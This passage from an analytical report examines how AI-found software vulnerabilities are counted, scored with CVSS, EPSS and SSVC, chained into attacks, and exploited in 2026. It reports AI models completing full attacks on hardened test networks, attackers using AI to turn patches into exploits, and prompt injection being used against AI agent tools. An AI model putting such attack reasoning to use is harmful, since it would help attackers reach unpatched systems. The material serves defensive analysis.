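Automatic labelling is cheap enough to fill the gap in labelling. In a small trial by Nong and colleagues, three people took a median of 4.2 minutes to label a vulnerability, while CWEAgent took about a minute and cost seven cents. In 160 hours a month, a person could label roughly 2,300 vulnerabilities and the tool roughly 9,300. The tool could cover the 10,740 disclosures in August 2026 by running for more hours or in several copies, but people who can tell when it is wrong are scarce.

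### Which flaws count as AI-found

Counts of the flaws AI has found vary widely. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 1,061 CVE records for AI-assisted discoveries, merging a list from the University of California, Berkeley, with the company's own list of flaws credited to Anthropic. Securin's comparison at the end of July used only 186. AISLE alone counts 231, so Securin's set can't include all of AISLE's finds, although AISLE's total includes some flaws from 2025 and may have grown since July.

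A count that omits many of the flaws AISLE found would probably overstate the share of memory corruption among AI's finds, because cross-site scripting was the most common label in the sample that Simecek and colleagues studied. Securin's set is so small that a few prolific finders and their favourite projects can determine the result. VulnCheck's longer list should be less affected, but it still includes only flaws for which somebody acknowledged using AI.

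The line between human and AI discoveries is also unclear. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, quotes the researcher Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging program, with a couple of basic prompts and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Another researcher might have reported the same flaw without mentioning Claude, while a company that sells an AI scanner has an incentive to credit its product for work its staff helped with.

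In other cases, outsiders have only indirect evidence. Garrity found that disclosures for Google's Chrome browser had risen by 563 per cent and suspected AI tools, but had no confirmation of which tools Google used. GitHub's disclosures rose by 476 per cent, and no single reporter accounted for more than about 3 per cent of them. Many people seem to have started using AI at the same time, and most of the flaws they found may never be listed as AI discoveries.

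A rough calculation suggests how many AI-found flaws could be missing from the credited count. VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 disclosures in the first half of 2026, roughly 11,000 more than in the previous six months. Even if all 1,061 credited flaws were from this period, they would account for only about a tenth of the increase. Some of the rest has other causes, such as more organisations issuing records. But if AI was behind even half of the increase, it found several times as many flaws without credit as with it, and the comparison group includes all the uncredited ones.

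Counting AI finds as human ones would make the difference between the two look smaller than it is. Suppose memory corruption makes up 50 per cent of AI finds and 15 per cent of human finds, a gap of 35 points. If a third of the finds credited to humans came from AI, memory corruption would make up about 27 per cent of that group, and the measured gap would shrink to 23 points.

The example assumes that credited and uncredited AI finds have the same mix of weaknesses, but they may not. Companies that publicise their discoveries have often searched well-known C projects, while an independent researcher with an AI subscription may be searching website plug-ins. Crediting every AI find correctly might therefore reduce the share of memory corruption among them. The two biases have opposite effects, and there is no good estimate of which is larger.

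### From 23,019 candidates to 126 records

The gap between what Anthropic reported and what reached the CVE catalogue is larger still. VulnCheck found that only 126 of the company's 23,019 findings had become published CVE records by July 2026, and treated this as one sign that people had overhyped AI discovery. But Anthropic's own figures from May show that most of the 23,019 were candidates that nobody outside the company had yet reviewed.

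| Stage | May 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number reported to maintainers is a fairer baseline than the number of candidates. VulnCheck says Anthropic's public ledger had stayed at 1,611 entries since its launch in May, so about 8 per cent of the reported flaws had CVE records by July. By 2 November, Anthropic counted 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, though one flaw can have both.

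Some of the candidates are not real vulnerabilities. The outside firms confirmed 91 per cent of those they had reviewed by May, but Anthropic sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports directly to maintainers, at their request, and warned that these might include false positives. Maintainers can also apply a stricter standard. Garrity reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, accepted only one of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview. The others were false positives or bugs with no effect on security. Five reports are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a real bug may never become a vulnerability record.

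The delay probably favours familiar weaknesses, because a flaw that a crash can prove is processed faster than a strange one that needs a long explanation. The first 126 records contain no new weakness types, but because of this bias, that is weaker evidence for the conservative view than the same result for all the confirmed flaws would be. The waiting candidates don't support the bold view either, since nobody has shown that any of them is a new type.

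Anthropic notes that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so the flaw gets no public label and never enters the statistics. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs that the security company reported in 70 codebases with the help of AI. The company had confirmed 1,357 of them, and maintainers had merged fixes for 466. These figures count bugs, not CVE records. It is hard to say how leaving out fixes without advisories changes the mix of weakness types.

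Published records can be hard to match to their finders. Patrick Garrity's team at VulnCheck found that Anthropic's ledger listed a CVE number for only 14 of its published flaws, although all of them had one. VulnCheck later found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. Timing may explain part of the mismatch, because Anthropic lists a number only after the disclosure period has ended and the record is public. A researcher who relied on the ledger alone would have put many of Claude's finds in the wrong group.

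A modest study could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could take flaws from the same projects and months, ask each finder whether AI had helped, and have two people label every flaw from its patch without knowing who found it. The labelers would also need to be allowed to answer that no existing CWE entry fits. At 4.2 minutes per label, labeling 1,000 flaws would take the two about 140 hours in total.

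## How chaining changes severity scores and risk estimates

Most organisations have more known flaws than they can fix at once. *Prioritizing patching*, by Wixey of the security company Sophos, cites research in which the median organisation could fix 15 per cent of its open vulnerabilities in a month. Patching teams therefore rank flaws, and most of their tools rate each one separately. If AI makes exploit chains easy to build, a company could correctly rank every flaw by individual rating and still leave an attacker a complete route through its network.

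### How CVSS builds a score

The CVSS number that people usually quote is the Base score, which covers a flaw's fixed properties. In version 3.1, an analyst rates how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much harm follows. Each rating has a set value, and FIRST combines the values with a formula. This is the simpler form, for a flaw whose effects don't cross a security boundary:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
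- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Base score = exploitability + impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

The formula's constants come from expert judgment rather than physical measurement. A group of specialists sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, and FIRST worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those bands. Version 4.0 drops the formula. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), experts compared 270 groups of ratings with one another, and an algorithm also used to rank chess players put the groups in order. A CVSS score is therefore closer to a rank than a measurement, so adding two scores together doesn't produce a meaningful number.

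Analysts also have to score only the harm they are confident the flaw itself allows. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* gives the example of a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who requests it. The flaw scores 7.5, for loss of confidentiality only, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. This rule is sensible for one flaw, but in an exploit chain a second flaw may give the attacker access to a login page where the password works.

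### A local flaw and a remote flaw

Both guides let analysts score a chain as well as its parts, though FIRST says this is "not a formal metric". The chain's score combines the exploitability of the flaw that lets the attacker in with the impact of the most harmful flaw. In FIRST's example, flaw A lets an ordinary local user take full control, and flaw B lets a remote attacker run code with limited effect if a user does something such as opening a file. The guide gives only the ratings, so the scores below are calculated with the version 3.1 formula.

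| | Flaw A | Flaw B | Chain (B, then A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local (0.55) | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | Low (0.62) | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | Required (0.62) | Required (0.62) |
| Harm of each kind | High (0.56) | Low (0.22) | High (0.56) |
| Exploitability | 1.83 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
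| Impact | 5.87 | 3.37 | 5.87 |
| Base score | 7.8 | 6.3 | 8.8 |

A company that patches only flaws scoring 9 or above would fix neither A nor B, even if somebody had scored the chain, because the chain's score of 8.8 is also below 9. With a threshold of 8, the chain would qualify for patching, but neither flaw would qualify on its own.

A threshold of 7 would work here because fixing A breaks the chain. But Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* points out that such a threshold can require a company to act on more than half of all published vulnerabilities, far more than most companies can manage.

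If flaw B needed no action from a user, it would score 7.3 and the chain would score 9.8. Two flaws rated "high" would then form a "critical" attack, although neither flaw would meet a threshold of 9.

The guidance to use the "least-restrictive" exploitability ratings is also easy to misread. An analyst who chose the least restrictive rating for each metric separately would take "no user interaction" from A and score the original chain 9.8, although the attack still fails unless a user cooperates. The worked example shows that FIRST means the whole set of ratings from the flaw that starts the attack.

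Single scores are most misleading for flaws that are useful only in a chain, such as one that reveals the Linux kernel's location in memory to an ordinary user. This leak scores 3.3 if its confidentiality impact is rated low. A flaw that lets the same user write to the kernel's memory scores 7.0, because the kernel's location is randomized, which makes the attack complexity high. Together the two flaws score 7.8, but a team sorting by individual score would put the leak near the bottom of its list.

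Version 4.0 handles this slightly better because it separates the defences an attacker must get around from other conditions that must already hold. Its advice and example for chains are unchanged.

Analysts scoring a chain have to go back to the ratings and score it as a new attack, because they can't calculate 8.8 from 7.8 and 6.3. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* about EPSS, another scoring system, says that CVSS "cannot be used to combine the scores of multiple vulnerabilities". This seems to conflict with FIRST's position that chains can be scored, but the two are compatible if "combine" means arithmetic on finished scores.

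FIRST suggests publishing a chain's score in a disclosure notice on a web page, alongside each flaw and its individual score. Software that sorts CVE records by score will usually miss the chain's score there.

The guides also let analysts list the weakness types that attackers often chain with the flaw, optionally by CWE number. Such a list would give CWE labels a direct use in assessing chains. It would work best for a flaw that needs something specific from the other flaw in the chain, because if the flaw needs only a general foothold, many different weakness types can provide it.

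Nobody could score every combination of flaws. A network with 100 unpatched flaws has 9,900 ordered pairs, and most are useless to an attacker because the first flaw doesn't provide anything the second requires. Sorting flaws by what they provide leaves far fewer pairs to check. If ten of the 100 give an attacker a foothold and 20 others raise the privileges of someone who already has one, there are only 200 pairs of that kind.

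### EPSS and the KEV catalogue

For each published CVE record, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days, whereas CVSS rates how bad the result of exploitation would be. EPSS uses a statistical model trained on past attempts. According to FIRST, the features linked to exploitation include the product, the availability of exploit code and the category of weakness.

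Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS and sells support for it, announced that version 5 would be released on 15 June 2026. On the company's accuracy measure, random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. The new version scored 0.633, and the old one scored 0.514 on the same data.

EPSS can account for some chains that attackers already use. If criminals regularly use a modest flaw as the second step of an attack, their attempts enter the training data and raise the estimates for similar flaws. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, similarly notes that a flaw scoring 9.8 in obscure software may be less dangerous than a 6.5 "actively chained in ransomware campaigns". A model trained on attackers' past choices will be slower to reflect combinations that became practical only when AI reduced the effort they require.

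FIRST explains that EPSS probabilities can give the chance of attempts against at least one flaw in a set. Ten flaws at 2 per cent each give about 18 per cent, if the attempts are independent. An exploit chain needs *all* of its flaws, so the probability that matters is that of attempts against all of them. For two flaws at 2 per cent each, this would be 0.04 per cent if the attempts were independent, but attackers who chain two flaws use them together on purpose. If attackers never used one without the other, the joint probability would be 2 per cent, fifty times higher. The separate estimates don't show which case applies.

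Some links in an attack chain never get an EPSS estimate. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, notes that EPSS only scores vulnerabilities with a CVE number. EPSS therefore leaves out flaws awaiting disclosure and problems that never receive a number, such as a badly configured server, though an attacker can use both. It also does not account for a company's own defences or the harm an attack would do.

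KEV catalogues are simpler, since they only record past exploitation. CISA has published its catalogue since November 2021, according to O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate*. Industrial Cyber's *CISA works to transform vulnerability management, as number and complexity remain challenging* reports that a binding directive required US federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws. A flaw scoring 3.3 can qualify if attackers have used it, so the catalogue can include minor links in a chain that a CVSS threshold would exclude. But it gives no warning of a combination before an attack, and it lists flaws individually, so fixing one entry may leave the other flaws in the chain unfixed.

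Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* quotes Anthropic's advice to patch the KEV list first and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. This is a good way to focus limited time on flaws that attackers are likely to use. But like the CVSS threshold, it can miss two flaws that each score below the cutoff and that attackers can combine.

Combining several ratings into one score doesn't fully account for chaining either. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives a sample formula from the security consultancy Mandiant that weights the CVSS score at 20 per cent, the machine's importance and exposure at 40 and the threat from attackers at 40. Replacing flaw B's 6.3 with the chain's 8.8 would raise the total by only five points out of 100. The exposure rating may distort the total more, because a machine with no internet connection gets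 a lower score even if a flaw elsewhere gives attackers a way to reach it.

Czarniak's formula also raises the threat rating for weakness types that AI agents exploit easily. That may help for now, but the ExploitBench results suggest that weakness type will become a less useful input as models improve.

### SSVC and missing barriers

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. CISA (2022) publishes a version for government bodies and critical infrastructure. An analyst answers four questions:

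1. Is there no known exploit, a public demonstration, or active exploitation?
2. Could an attacker automate the attack?
3. Does the flaw give partial or total control of the affected software?
4. Would the effect on essential work and public well-being be low, medium or high?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" and "Track*" mean patching on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means patching sooner, and "Act" means patching as soon as possible.

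Of the tools described here, SSVC deals with chains most directly. Under SSVC, an attack counts as automatable only if an attacker can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. One effective barrier, such as a login page, makes the answer "No". But CISA tells analysts to change the answer if another unpatched flaw removes that barrier, for example by giving any visitor a guest account.

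Under CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)*, an analyst can't treat a flaw as automatable merely because another flaw might be chained with it. If flaw B lets an attacker find systems that contain flaw A, that covers only the first of four steps, and the analyst must still check the other three.

Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" raises the priority in eight of the 18 possible combinations of answers to the other three questions. Five of those eight require active exploitation. For a newly discovered flaw that nobody has attacked, the change raises the priority only if the possible effect on essential work and well-being is high, so a chain of new flaws in an ordinary office system would stay on the normal schedule.

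The question about control is also limited to the software that contains the flaw. A browser flaw that gives limited control of the browser is "partial" even if it starts an attack that ends with control of the whole computer. Flaws that reveal passwords giving total control are an exception.

SSVC also depends on the analyst knowing about the partner flaw. CISA lists random memory placement as an example of a barrier. An analyst could reasonably answer "No" in March because of that barrier, and an AI system could find a leak in April that defeats it. The first flaw's record might not change, so somebody has to remember to reassess it.

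### Retries and the chance of detection

None of these tools estimates how likely a particular chain is to work, which depends heavily on how often an attacker can try. The following illustrative figures assume an attack with four steps, each of which succeeds on 30 per cent of tries.

Suppose an attack has four steps, and each try at a step has an independent 30 per cent chance of success. With one try per step, the chance of completing the attack is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8 per cent. With ten tries per step, the chance of passing any one step is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent, and the chance of passing all four is 89 per cent. An AI agent that is no more skilful than a person could therefore still be far more dangerous if it can repeat failed steps with little effort.

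Detection, by contrast, lowers the chance of success. Suppose the attacker has unlimited tries, but each try has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed by defenders, who then end the attack even if that try would have succeeded. A try then succeeds unnoticed 28.5 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.3), ends in detection 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise leads to another try. The chance of passing a step is 28.5 ÷ (28.5 + 5), or 85 per cent, and the chance of passing all four is 52 per cent.

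| Tries per step | Chance of detection per try | Chance of passing one step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 30% | 0.8% |
| Ten | None | 97% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 85% | 52% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 73% | 28% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 55% | 9% |

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so the models tested there were closer to the second row than to the last three.

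All these figures depend on the assumption that each try is independent of the others, which is often false. If an exploit fails because the target runs a different version of the software, for example, every retry will fail too. If "30 per cent" meant that a step always works on 30 per cent of networks and never on the rest, the chance would stay at 0.8 per cent regardless of the number of retries.

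The steps can also depend on one another. A company that neglects its web server probably neglects its internal machines too, so an attacker who passes the first step has better odds at the second. In the extreme case, where the same 30 per cent of networks are open to every step, the chance of completing the attack is 30 per cent even without retries. A failed attempt can also alert a security team, which makes the next attempt more likely to be detected.

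An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can keep trying different ones. If the chance of success is 0.8 per cent against each of 100 similar companies, the chance of at least one success is about 56 per cent. A low probability for one company can therefore mean a serious risk across an industry.

### Cyber thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks rate a model's abilities rather than individual flaws, and set the levels of ability at which a company should add safeguards. In the versions in force at the end of 2025, the three leading American laboratories differed in how they treated hacking.

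OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels. A model reached "High" if it removed existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reached "Critical" if it could either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

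Both routes to "Critical" usually involve chaining. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", and AISI said in December 2026 that their success on its hardest simulated network supported the rating. The models completed a whole attack on a hardened network, so the result is better evidence for the second route than for the first, which requires writing zero-day exploits for many real systems.

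Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal threshold for hacking, but it listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and gave the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as an example. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reached the threshold if it helped enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale, regardless of how many flaws the attacks used.

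None of these thresholds mentions weakness types. This fits the view that combining flaws matters more than their type, but it is weak support because the frameworks are meant for deciding how to handle a model, not which flaw to patch. A hospital can learn from a "Critical" rating that attackers may soon be more capable, but not which of its 100 flaws to fix first.

### Breaking a chain

One argument against revising every severity score is that a chain fails if any flaw it depends on is fixed, so a defender can stop it without fixing the others or even knowing about them. In FIRST's example, patching either A or B prevents the 8.8 attack, although the remaining flaw still allows a less severe one.

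Few flaws may need urgent attention. Wixey cites research that defenders ever detect exploitation of only 2 to 5 per cent of published vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) covers a forecast by FIRST, which the year's total has since far exceeded. It says that the share of vulnerabilities needing fast action has held steady and that the patching burden "stays flat". Those two claims don't quite agree, because a steady share of a growing total is a growing number. Still, raising the score of every flaw that might be chained with another would make the urgent ones harder to pick out.

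Defenders can also search for chains, and they have the advantage of knowing how their machines connect and being able to test them without hiding. The earlier example had ten footholds and 20 ways to raise privileges, which made 200 possible pairs. Fixing the ten footholds would break all 200 pairs with a tenth of the patches needed to fix everything. A list sorted by CVSS score might put those ten last, since footholds often have limited effects on their own.

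This works only for flaws defenders know about. An attacker with an undisclosed eleventh foothold, or a stolen password, could still use any of the 20 remaining flaws. If chaining becomes common, defences that don't depend on finding a particular flaw are therefore more valuable. Czarniak recommends dividing internal networks into small zones, checking identity at every connection and using pre-tested automatic responses to contain an intruder.

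The illustrative attack allows a rough comparison of such measures with patching. With unlimited tries and a 5 per cent chance of detection on each, the attacker succeeds 52 per cent of the time. If a patch forces the attacker to use a harder replacement for one step, which works on 10 per cent of tries instead of 30, the chance of success falls to 40 per cent. If the company instead raises its chance of detecting each try from 5 to 10 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to 28 per cent, because better detection affects all four steps. If the attacker has no replacement for the patched step, the chance falls to zero.

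## Whether attackers exploit what AI finds

The odds in the illustrative attack were invented, but several organisations record which flaws attackers use in practice. Those records can show whether the growth in known flaws has led to more exploitation. The Next Web (2026) reports that Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622, and the company credited AI discovery for the increase.

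More disclosures don't necessarily lead to more attacks, because attackers already had plenty of flaws to choose from. Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's threat research group, calculated that halfway through 2026, 46 per cent of the exploited flaws it was tracking dated from 2025 or earlier.

### Two exploitation rates

*A First Look at the 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Duke and Garrity, 2026) presented VulnCheck's results on 29 July 2026, the day Securin published Verma's comparison. The two companies seemed to disagree. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited AI-found flaws about as often as other flaws, while Verma found that attackers had exploited AI-found flaws about four times as often.

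| | VulnCheck | Securin |
|---|---|---|
| AI-found flaws | 1,061 | 185 |
| Exploited by attackers | 14 | 4 |
| Exploitation rate | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.8–2.2% | 0.8–5.4% |
| Comparison rate | 1.4% | 0.52% |
| How the company calculated the comparison rate | Flaws of any age newly found to be exploited, divided by new CVE records | Exploited flaws published in 2026, divided by all flaws published in 2026 |

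The intervals, calculated here from the companies' counts, cover the underlying rates that are reasonably consistent with the data. The observed rates for AI-found flaws are 1.3 and 2.2 per cent, but their intervals overlap so much that the underlying rates could easily be the same. One more attack would have raised Securin's rate to 2.7 per cent.

The companies disagree mainly because they chose different comparison groups. VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent comes from 495 flaws it added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Of these, 148 had been public for more than a year before anyone reported an attack, and leaving them out lowers the comparison rate to about 1.0 per cent. Counting only the roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication lowers it to about 0.6 per cent, close to Securin's figure.

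VulnCheck's own data therefore suggest that attackers exploited AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other new flaws. Securin's excess is also unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the rate were 0.52 per cent, about one flaw in a group of 185 would be exploited on average, and four or more would be exploited only about 2 per cent of the time.

This doesn't mean that attackers prefer flaws found by AI. The products on VulnCheck's list of exploited AI finds include Windows, the Linux kernel and BeyondTrust's remote-access software, all attractive targets. Mosk found that before Project Glasswing began, attackers exploited 1.8 per cent of the flaws in the participating firms' products within two months, against 0.9 per cent for other firms outside China. If people point AI systems at widely used software, attackers will exploit more of the flaws found there, but they would do so whoever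 found them. Researchers may also be more likely to explain how they found a flaw once it becomes famous, which would add exploited flaws to the AI-credited group.

Exploitation rates also depend on which catalogue is used, so a rate from one can't safely be compared with a baseline from another. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495 newly exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 and puts CISA's total at 82. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as bait and saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against them. CISA had added only 12 of those 61 to its catalogue.

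### Firms with early access to Mythos Preview

Mosk's study of Project Glasswing partly avoids the problem of different products by following the same firms over time. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that got something new with the change at firms that didn't.

Suppose attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of the flaws that firms publish before getting the model and 0.7 per cent of those they publish afterwards. At firms without the model, the share rises from 0.6 to 0.8 per cent over the same period. The first share falls by 0.7 percentage points and the second rises by 0.2, so the estimated effect of the model is a fall of 0.9 points. The method removes any constant difference between the groups and any change that affects both equally. It assumes that, without the model, the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

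The main analysis compares the 13 firms with early access to 267 Chinese firms. Disclosures at the firms with access rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison group made almost no difference, since they published only ten flaws in the period.

At the firms with access, the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, or about two-thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4 per cent. But the Chinese firms are a poor comparison group for exploitation, because attackers exploited only eight of their flaws within three months of publication, against 59 at the firms with access. People also discover attacks on Chinese products much later, at a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication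 for the firms with access.

Mosk therefore also used 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe, as a comparison group. Relative to these firms, the share of flaws exploited within three months again fell by about two-thirds, but the fall within one month was too small to distinguish from chance. The *number* of exploited flaws did not change detectably. Both before and after the launch, the firms with access published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

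Much of the fall in the share of flaws that are exploited comes from the rise in disclosures. Before the launch, the firms with access published about 340 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited 6.5, or 1.9 per cent. If disclosures rise by two-thirds and attackers still exploit 6.5 a month, the share falls to 1.1 per cent.

The fall was concentrated in zero-days exploited in the wild, and this has a similar explanation. Software makers often learn about such a flaw because somebody notices an attack. A model finds flaws by reading code instead, so a large number of these lowers the share of zero-days even if attackers use as many as before. The firms with access had about four zero-days a month, and that number didn't change detectably either.

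Defenders would gain most if they found flaws that attackers would otherwise have discovered and used. Mosk's results are consistent with this but don't show that it has happened. The benefit could take time to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

The extra flaws had EPSS estimates about as high as those of earlier flaws, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures, so the extra flaws were not obviously harmless. Mosk suggests that the number of exploited flaws stayed level because attackers have limited time and skilled people, and so choose the flaws that promise the best return. Cheap AI agents could remove that limit.

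Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". The group that gained access has only 13 firms, so a few unusual ones could affect the result, and Anthropic did not choose the 13 at random. The result for the number of exploited flaws is also imprecise, and over three months is compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40 per cent.

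The estimated effect on disclosures also depends on which firms are used for comparison. Against the 26 large firms, disclosures rose by about 40 per cent instead of 120. That comparison covers only flaws published up to May 2026, because Anthropic widened access to the model in June, possibly to some of the 26. The comparison with Chinese firms is limited in another way, because they could not use any Anthropic model. When Mosk separated out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February, the rise linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63 per cent.

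### Weakness types at the same firms

Mosk also estimated the increase in disclosures by weakness type, which helps answer the earlier question of whether AI changes the mix. Mosk first separates memory errors from all other flaws. A second grouping separates flaws that an automatic test can confirm, such as memory errors and injection, from those that require an understanding of the software's purpose, such as missing authorization and weak cryptography. The percentages below are calculated from Mosk's estimates for the comparison with Chinese firms.

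| Kind of flaw | Estimated rise in disclosures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 90% | 23–195% |
| All other known types | 116% | 38–236% |
| Flaws an automatic test can confirm | 128% | 56–234% |
| Flaws no automatic test can confirm | 105% | 32–220% |
| All flaws | 119% | 46–228% |

Memory errors rose no faster than other flaws, and the intervals overlap almost completely. This suggests that memory errors are more likely to be overrepresented among AI-found flaws because people mostly point AI systems at code where these errors are common than because the systems are especially good at finding them. Even before the launch, memory errors made up 33 per cent of the labelled flaws at the firms with access, compared with 15.5 per cent at other firms outside China.

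The intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate change in the mix. The figures also include flaws that people found without AI, which could hide a change too. Because the study relies on existing CWE labels, it can't show whether any of the flaws were of a new type.

The exploited share fell because attackers were less likely to use the extra flaws, and the most likely reason is the way people found them. The mix of weaknesses doesn't explain the fall, because Mosk compared flaws of the same weakness type and adjusted for severity.

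Attackers still concentrate on products that are easy to reach from the internet. VulnCheck found that content management systems, which people use to run websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Many of these were in plug-ins for WordPress, where injection flaws are common. A company that moved all its attention to memory errors because AI finds so many would neglect the software that attackers exploit most often.

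### Google's monthly counts

The increase in exploitation is clearer in Google's figures. According to Mascellino, Google's researchers saw attackers exploit an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the remainder) | 2.5 | 7 |
| Total | 10.5 | 18 |

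N-days account for about 60 per cent of the increase, although zero-days still make up most of the total. The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August, when there were 22. Without that month, the 2026 monthly average would be between nine and ten.

Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports a larger change among the most dangerous flaws. In the first eight months of 2026, attackers exploited 75 flaws that Google rates as high-risk, compared with 28 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was about four times as high in 2026.

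Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits. An attacker can compare the code before and after a patch, work out what mistake the change corrects, and write an input that triggers the mistake on machines that still lack the patch. Skilled people have done this for years, but a language model can do much of the reading. If this explanation is right, every patch that AI helps defenders produce also shows attackers how to attack those who are slow to install it.

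VulnCheck's data offer some support. The median time from publication to first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. However, a larger supply of recent flaws could lower the median even if attackers worked no faster. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a general rush to exploit new patches.

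Google's count of exploited flaws rose slightly more slowly than disclosures. The 127 flaws it saw attackers exploit in 2025 were about 0.26 per cent of that year's disclosures, and it puts the rate for 2026 at 0.23 per cent. VulnCheck found a much wider gap, with newly exploited flaws up 10 per cent on the previous six months and CVE records up 45 per cent. Its figures stop in June, so they miss the two months with the most disclosures.

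Attackers have started to exploit AI products too. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI software in the first half of the year. Attackers used two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to break in, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency miners. Markovic reports that attackers get such tools to run code through prompt injection or specially written workflow files. Prompt injection is one of the few recent additions to CWE, so at least one newer weakness type is used in real attacks. But Google had confirmed exploitation of only a handful of the more than 1,500 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026, and it had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure.

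### Three fast cases

Three AI-found flaws show how quickly attackers and exploit writers can respond to a disclosure.

| Product and record | Who found the flaw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| BeyondTrust, CVE-2026-1731 | Hacktron AI's agent | One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven |
| nginx, CVE-2026-42945 | An AI system, according to Securin | 37 different public exploits appeared in a little over a week |
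| Apache ActiveMQ, CVE-2026-34197 | Naveen Sunkavally, with Claude | Attackers exploited it, and CISA added it to its catalogue |

The BeyondTrust case is the best documented. Greig reports that after breaking in, the attackers gained higher privileges, stole data and installed other malicious software. The command injection flaw gave them their first access to a company, and they used other methods for the rest of the attack, which is broadly consistent with the chaining view.

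Garrity reports confirmed exploitation of the ActiveMQ flaw. The nginx case is weaker evidence of attacks, because its 37 public exploits are working demonstrations that researchers may have written for testing. They make an attack easier but don't show that anyone carried one out.

There is no evidence in any of these cases that attackers knew about the flaw before its disclosure. AI discovery may have made things worse, since attackers might never have found these flaws themselves. But somebody with a similar model probably would have found them eventually, and then no patch would have existed. Which effect is larger depends on how soon attackers would have found the same flaws and how quickly customers install patches. Nobody has measured the first well.

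Three cases chosen for their speed also can't show that AI-found flaws are exploited unusually fast. About 15 per cent of newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue were first attacked between one and 31 days after publication, and another 23 per cent on or before the day of publication. Google describes confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

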